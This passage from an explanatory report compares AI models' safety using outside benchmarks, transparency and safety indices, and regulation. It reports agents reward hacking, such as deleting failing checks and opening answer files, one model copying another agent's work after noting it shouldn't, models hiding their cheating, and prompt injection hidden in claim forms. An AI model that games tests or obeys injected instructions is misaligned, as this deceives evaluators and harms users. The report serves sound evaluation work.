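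Neither column describes the product of a company that builds on another firm's model. The insurance company can measure how much its documents affect the chatbot's answers by running the same prompts several times with the documents connected and several times without them. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Providers don't always announce such changes, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that comparing new and old answers to the same questions can reveal them.

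## What independent comparisons of models show

Choosing between models is easier when one tester has run all of them under the same conditions. System cards rarely allow that comparison, because each developer picks its own tests and settings. Several outside groups published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. In three of them, models from very large companies had some of the worst results.

### Cheating and hidden instructions

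The broadest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched it on 1 December 2026. The tracker covered 78 models and 17 benchmarks at launch, but few models have results on every benchmark. Gray Swan has tested the safeguards of 54 models against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 models for reward hacking.

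Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. An agent told to repair a program, for example, might delete the check that the program fails. Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and recorded the share of runs in which they cheated.

Another benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model will read. For example, a fraudster might add a line to a claim form telling an insurer's chatbot to approve the claim. The score is how often the attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

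The reward-hacking rates in the table for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's page. The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the other figures come from iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report.

| Test | Model | Developer | Weights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
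| Reward hacking | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Closed | 8.0% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Closed | 18.6% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open | 64.7% |
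| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Open | 94.3% |

The order of the top models is uncertain. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) reports a lowest reward-hacking rate of 0.7%, for a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models that doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra. Grok 4.7's rate is so much higher that this uncertainty doesn't affect its comparison with those models.

The prompt-injection scores depend on the number of attacks. If a model fails within 15 attacks with probability *P*, and the attacks are independent and equally likely to work, each one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/15). That is about 17% for the Nvidia model and 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 hidden instructions would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one past Argon. Real attacks aren't independent, but a company whose chatbot reads documents from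 strangers shouldn't treat Argon's 2.3% failure rate within 15 attacks as close to zero.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which worked. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### What it costs to get past safeguards

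FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated what an attacker would have to spend. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's researchers describe testing four models from four large developers with the same attacks under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking.

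Researchers found no way to break Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, and the weaker of the two cost less than a hundredth as much as the strongest models would.

The $14,000 is a minimum. If each attempt costs $1 and one in 200 works, an attacker will spend about $200 on average to succeed. When no attempt has worked, the testers know only that success is too rare to have appeared in their tests. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

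Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. It says every weakness it found is of a known type with a known defence. If that is right, Google and xAI could have fixed these weaknesses without new research, and both companies had the money to do so.

FAR.AI argues that everyone's safety depends on the available model with the weakest safeguards, because attackers can try one model after another. The argument is strongest for models that are both capable and poorly protected.

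### Twenty models and ten policies

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared 20 commercial models on more everyday rules, such as not helping with scams and including a disclaimer with any medical advice. Contreras used software from Aymara AI, where he works, to turn each of ten written policies into 25 prompts designed to make a model break it. A judge model then marked each answer pass or fail. Halcyon provided early funding for the work.

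The 20 models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. With 250 prompts per model, the standard error is 2 or 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. But the averages for the ten policies differed even more. Models passed 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation and 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. A tester who chose different policies could make all the models look much safer or much less safe.

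Some of that difference comes from how Contreras produced the prompts. For sexual content, he gave the software extra instructions to make the prompts more challenging, and for three policies he supplied examples. The policies are also debatable. For example, the impersonation policy forbids content falsely attributed to a real person, which could rule out an obvious parody. Contreras doesn't claim that everyone should adopt his policies, and he designed the software so that a company could test a model against its own policies.

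### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has tested Chinese open-weight models through CAISI. Its September 2025 report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. Similarly, CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models.

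CAISI was part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The government therefore had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with enough computing power can run similar tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A bigger problem is that most of the American models in the comparison were closed. If the Chinese models did worse, the cause could be their country of origin, their open weights or something else about how DeepSeek trained them.

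### How much the choice of test matters

Several groups have measured how often models cheat, and their figures differ widely. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench, which leaves a file containing the answer where an agent will come across it. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports the results from September 2026, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports later results.

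Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its hacking tests. It tested five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute's figures in the table come from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
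| CheatBench, September | 48.2% (Astra) | – | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) | – |
| CheatBench, later | – | 11% (Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) | 75% (Gemini) |
| AI Security Institute | 12.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 7.8% (Mythos Preview) | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of the model versions differ between the comparisons, and so do the definitions. The AI Security Institute counts actions that break an explicit rule or go beyond the scope of the task. In CheatBench, nobody told the agents not to use the answer file, so some people might call opening it resourceful. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the benchmark, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control.

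In at least one case, though, a model's own notes suggest more than a misunderstanding. One of Anthropic's Opus models had failed seven times to design a protein when it found another agent's calculations. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

An average can also hide large differences between types of task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of CheatBench's game tasks but on every task that involved complex reports or knowledge questions. A company that wants an agent to write reports would learn little from the results on games.

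The models' ranking seems more reliable than their exact cheating rates. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the Grok and Gemini models in both Gray Swan's results and the later CheatBench results. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure such results mean much outside the test settings.

Cheating can also distort other comparisons, because a model that finds a shortcut through a hacking test may look like a better hacker than it is. The AI Security Institute found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did, even when it passes.

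### Size, openness, country and money

These comparisons show that a large company can't be relied on to produce a well-behaved model. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, made Gemini 4 Argon, which had the best prompt-injection result that Gray Swan reported. But its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of reward-hacking runs, while its Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Google's size, wealth and home country can't explain this difference, because Google made both models. The cause must be something about the models themselves, perhaps how Google trained them or which problems its engineers had worked on by then.

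When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the results varied among OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons.

Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests. One plausible reason is that a company running its own closed model can put filters around it. Another is that leading open-weight models are some months behind in capability, which may make them worse at recognising a trick. But openness can't fully explain the results, since Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are closed and still cheated in more than half of their runs.

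There is less evidence on whether a developer's country matters. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American model, did worse on prompt injection than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and both have open weights. One pair of models can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to attribute DeepSeek's poor results to its being Chinese.

Spending on safety probably matters. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. But none of these comparisons measured spending, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains. Google and xAI could have invested as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, so their weaker safeguards are probably due to different priorities rather than a shortage of money.

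### Whether the testers are independent

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, including some whose models it may rank. The worry about business ties in the evaluators' open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, applies here too, because Gray Swan could lose a customer by publishing a harsh result.

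Gray Swan built 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Those 12 cover risks to businesses, such as data leaks and bias. The figures for reward hacking and prompt injection come from the other five. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection and in the November contest, which suggests that Gray Swan didn't protect its partner in those tests. Nvidia could still have influenced what the 12 benchmarks it helped build measure.

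Gray Swan may have another conflict of interest, because it sells protection against the kinds of attack it measures and may benefit when models look vulnerable. The day after the launch, it added prompt-injection results for a version of the Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The same update added a credit for Meta to the reward-hacking benchmark, so Nvidia may not be the only developer that contributed to the tests.

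The other testers have interests too. Contreras works for the company whose software he demonstrates and concludes that the field needs tools like it. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks involving external tools. Results that go against a tester's interest, such as Anthropic's finding that o3 was better aligned than its own models, deserve more trust.

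FAR.AI is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders to please, but it still has to raise money. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can verify less of its work. The best check is whether testers with different funders reach similar results, as Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety did for Opus 5.5 and Grok.

### The developers missing from the tables

Hardly any of the results that Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the other testers have highlighted come from very small developers. FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute covered only four companies between them. Moonshot and Z.ai are among the smaller developers in Gray Swan's results, but they train some of the strongest open-weight models, which makes them very different from a twenty-person company that fine-tunes somebody else's model.

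The comparisons are limited in what they can show about size because nearly all the developers in them are large. Poor results from Google, Nvidia and xAI show that being large isn't enough to make a developer's models safe. They don't show whether a small developer would do just as well. Finding that out would require testing many small developers' models.

Small companies can still use the results to choose a starting model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". The insurance company could compare the prompt-injection scores of several open-weight models before fine-tuning one, but would then have to test its own version. If it chose a model as easy to hijack as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, letting the chatbot approve claims without a person checking them would be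 unwise.

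## Whether publishing results changes what developers do

A published safety score can help customers without making any developer behave better. It holds a developer accountable only if someone can impose a consequence for a bad result, such as lost sales, embarrassment or a fine, and the developer then changes. Most studies can show that a result was published and that a developer later acted differently. They rarely document the pressure on the developer in between, so it is often unclear whether publication caused the change.

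### How three companies responded to a face-analysis audit

The best-known case in AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Existing photo collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so they built a benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

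The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall. But darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the faces, accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Poorer photographs from African parliaments could have explained this, so *Gender Shades* also gives results for South Africa alone, where the photographs were about as sharp as the European ones. There, Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else.

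The three companies received the results in December 2017, and the public learned their names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after getting the results, and the other two took about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong in May 2017 and August 2018.

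| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 9.8 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested → 31.4 | Not tested → 1.3 | Not tested → 7.1 | Not tested → 0.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested → 22.5 | Not tested → 1.3 | Not tested → 6.4 | Not tested → 0.0 |

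All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to. Face++ made slightly more errors on darker-skinned men, a difference of about two faces. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

The high error rates of Amazon and Kairos in 2018 are weak evidence that companies improve less when nobody names them, because nobody had tested these two in 2017. They could have improved just as fast as the named companies from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how quickly the two products improved. Amazon and Kairos could also read about the audit. The founder of Kairos responded to it publicly and seemed to take bias seriously, yet the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned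 women. As a small company, Kairos may have had fewer resources to fix the problem, or it may have felt less pressure.

The pressure on the named companies probably came from the press and from each other. The New York Times covered the results, and a company that did nothing would have looked worse next to two rivals that had improved. An audit of a single company wouldn't have created this pressure from rivals.

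Better scores on this benchmark don't prove that the products became fair. The companies never received the photographs, but the paper contained enough information for someone to collect the same photographs and train on them. IBM also published its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while outsiders measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the cases where its software was at least 99% confident.

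The audit also covered only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces.

In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Campaigners and politicians had been citing the audit for two years by then. But the announcements came during mass protests over racism and policing in the United States, and the protests probably mattered more than any error rate. One attempted remedy also caused a new problem, because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

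### Three editions of the transparency index

The audit followed a few products for about a year. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, has followed much larger companies since October 2023. A company gets one point for each yes on 100 questions about the information it discloses about its main model, such as what it pays the people who label its data.

The average score in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise to 58 in May 2024, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a fall to 41 in December 2025. The method, the questions and the list of companies all changed over this period, and only six companies appear in all three editions, so the averages may not mean that companies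 became more open and then less so.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The questions were the same in 2023 and 2024, and the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the rise didn't come from new questions or new companies. But in 2023 the researchers searched the web for answers, while in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports. Some of the rise may therefore come from companies pointing to published information that the researchers had missed.

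Bommasani and colleagues can partly separate these effects because they recorded which facts became public for the first time. New disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score in 2024, so much of the rise was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model scored in the index. But several companies earned some of their new points simply by stating that they didn't use outside workers to label data.

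It is unclear whether embarrassment over low scores caused the improvement. Companies in the index for the first time averaged 57.5 in 2024, only about a point below those that had been scored before. If a bad first result had been the main motive, the gap should have been larger. However, the newcomers had volunteered, and they could prepare because the questions were already public. Five of the 19 companies the researchers approached didn't take part, including Cohere and Inflection, which the first edition had scored without asking them for a report.

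The fall in 2025 is mostly due to a change in which companies were scored. Five developers that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four that replaced them, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell 17. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't write their own reports in 2025, so the researchers again had to search for the information themselves. The average for the other seven fell by only about 2 points, from 56 to 54.

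Even that small change is hard to interpret, because the questions had changed. Stanford University (2025) cites the new criteria as a caveat to the lower average, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, notes that the researchers set a higher standard for several questions. The seven companies may well have disclosed as much as before.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta wrote its own report both times, yet its score fell by 29 points, and stricter questions probably don't explain the whole drop.

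Company size is a poor predictor of these scores. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, but the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, are far smaller than Google or Meta. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before buying, which would give these companies a commercial reason to disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

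A high score on the index still doesn't mean that a model is safe, because the index gives credit for disclosing results, whether good or bad. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers couldn't judge how far contamination had raised the test scores.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on their safety practices, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, collects evidence in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing, and a panel of experts assigns the grades.

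Between the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2024 and the second in July 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+ and OpenAI's from D+ to C. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between those editions, so the grades aren't fully comparable. The next two editions are closer in design, since the *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use.

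| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 |

The average fell from 1.56 to 1.27, but about two-fifths of that drop comes from adding Mistral. The changes for the top three companies are too small to mean anything. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the summary table, although the text of the same document still gives it a C+.

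The new indicators aren't the main cause of the larger falls for xAI and DeepSeek, because they affected only the grade for current harms, and both companies also did worse on risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The panel may have become stricter, since two of its eight members had left and one had joined. Outsiders can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

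A few changes do look like responses to the index. In 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so in 2026. Anthropic shared details of its whistleblowing policy with the institute and promised to publish the policy soon, and it had done so by the next edition. But other groups were also campaigning for such policies, and California had passed a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, so the publication can't be attributed to the index alone.

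Companies can also gain points by cooperating with the institute in ways that have little to do with safety. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, partly because the rest of the framework was more detailed than its competitors'. The grade is therefore a weak deterrent, since a company can evidently improve it while retreating from its most important promise.

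### What made DeepSeek publish safety results

Cause and effect are easier to see in DeepSeek's case. The Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical report on how it had trained the model to reason. The report had no section on safety results, although anyone could download the model's weights.

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania quickly tested DeepSeek's R1 using an automated jailbreaking method on 50 random requests from HarmBench, an open benchmark. R1 blocked none of them, so its true failure rate against that attack was very probably above 94%. The same attack worked 86% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26% of the time on its o1-preview, so R1 did worse than both, but GPT-4o was also weak.

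In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that added safety results. DeepSeek had tested the model on several public benchmarks, including HarmBench, BBQ and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. It compared R1 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that adding its external filter made the system much safer. It also found that open-weight models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than closed ones.

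According to an editorial in *Nature*, the researchers added the new section after the journal's reviewers pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1. This is better evidence of what caused the change than either index provides. It also shows what kind of pressure worked, since DeepSeek wanted to publish in the journal and the reviewers could advise against it. The Cisco results may have encouraged the reviewers to ask for the information, but the editorial doesn't attribute their request to those results.

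The reviewers changed what DeepSeek disclosed about a model that had been public for eight months, but they couldn't make existing copies safer. People who run the weights themselves don't automatically get the filter. CAISI's DeepSeek tests, published later that September, found that an updated R1 was easy to jailbreak. One peer-reviewed paper also didn't make safety disclosure a habit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek still had no published safety framework, and the panel gave it an F for risk assessment.

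Open benchmarks still helped. Cisco's researchers could run HarmBench without DeepSeek's permission, and when reviewers asked DeepSeek for a test, it could use an existing one. A small developer in the same position could have used the same benchmarks.

### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Economists have studied public grades in other industries for much longer, with more data and better comparison groups. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

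Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects of publishing restaurant hygiene grades in a 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. After the grades appeared, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue began to depend on their hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner. For years this was the standard example of disclosure that works, because customers seemed to have acted on the grades and fewer people seemed to have fallen ill.

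Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the health result in 2019, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They collected more complete hospital records and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness in Los Angeles would therefore have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

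Their work doesn't overturn the finding that scores and revenue changed. But higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, because inspectors can be generous to a restaurant just below the cut-off for a grade. Many scores in Los Angeles were exactly 90, the lowest that earns an A. An AI benchmark graded by software is less open to such leniency, though developers can still aim for the cut-off. To find out whether a safety benchmark reduces harm, researchers would need data on incidents as well as scores, and a comparison group that an unrelated event hadn't disturbed.

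Report cards for heart surgeons had a more troubling effect. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon around 1991, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that the adjustments leave out, so they can improve their rates by turning away patients who seem riskier than their records suggest.

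In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients in other states. After report cards began in the two states, patients who received bypass surgery there were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Hospitals performed more operations on patients who needed them less, while sicker patients got less effective treatment. Patients were better matched to hospitals, one purpose of report cards, but overall costs rose and health got worse, especially for the sickest, at least in the short run.

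Edward Hannan and colleagues had reported in 1994 that New York's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' health, fell by 41% in four years. That sounds much better, but the two findings are compatible. Some surgeons probably did improve, and some of the worst stopped operating. However, a study of only people who had surgery leaves out the patients whom surgeons turned away, and hospitals that record more of their patients' illnesses look better after adjustment.

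A chatbot can score well on safety by refusing every question about poison, but benchmarks that include legitimate requests, such as XSTest, can detect this. A developer can also avoid difficult cases by reporting results only in English or only for its safest model, so a customer should check what a score leaves out.

### Which developers the law reaches

Legal penalties could attach consequences to published scores, most of which now have none. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. But lawmakers wrote the main safety disclosure rules for large developers.

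California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their tests for catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. These large developers can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may worry them more.

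New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the state later adopted California's revenue threshold. The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers relevant provisions of the New York and California laws, and of Illinois's SB 315, as background when they graded the companies. None of these measures requires a company to pass a particular benchmark.

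The company with the insurance chatbot is far below these thresholds. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the company's 15,000 answers average 500 tokens, one pass through them takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 300-millionth of California's threshold.

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than California's law does. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-weight models. The strictest duties, including model evaluation and adversarial testing, normally begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.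 If it can't find out that figure, it can use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold for an ordinary model. The insurance chatbot is about 100,000 times below that threshold.

The Act also lets small firms use simplified documents for high-risk systems and gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. For most violations by makers and users of AI systems, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of its turnover, while a large firm's is the higher.

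The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, and small signatories can ask the EU's AI Office for help with it. A developer of any size can skip an outside evaluation if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. That could save a small developer a lot of money, but the developer would need detailed information about the other model, which rivals rarely publish.

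There are good reasons to exempt small developers from most of these duties. Compliance has a large fixed cost. If it were $100,000 a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and 5% from a company with $2 million. Some small companies would close or never start, leaving the market to the large ones. Regulators also couldn't examine thousands of fine-tuned models properly, and the most dangerous abilities usually appear first in models that only rich companies can afford to train.

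The argument against exemptions is that a company's revenue doesn't show how capable its model is. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would fall below California's revenue threshold however capable its model was. Computing power is a better guide, but removing the safeguards from a strong open-weight model can take too little of it to reach a threshold.

The high transparency scores of AI21 Labs and Writer suggest that small developers can manage disclosure, at least if they have some staff and paying customers, which also weakens the case for exempting them. Most start-ups in the survey by Bessen and colleagues, though small, changed how they worked after European privacy law took effect. Exemptions also leave customers unable to tell whether a small developer that publishes nothing has tested its model.

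Lawmakers could base developers' duties on risk and keep paperwork light for those who pose less of it. For example, a developer that publishes a fine-tuned version of a strong open-weight model could have to run a public refusal benchmark before and after fine-tuning and report both scores. The computing would usually cost very little. Some developers might train for the test, as restaurants and surgeons adapted to being scored, so the rule would have to require a benchmark that includes harmless requests and changes its questions regularly.

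Williams and colleagues expect that rules for the original developers will have to cover the risks of later modification. They think direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Even a very small start-up that trains a powerful open-weight model on virology papers could fit that description, but the insurance company is unlikely to.
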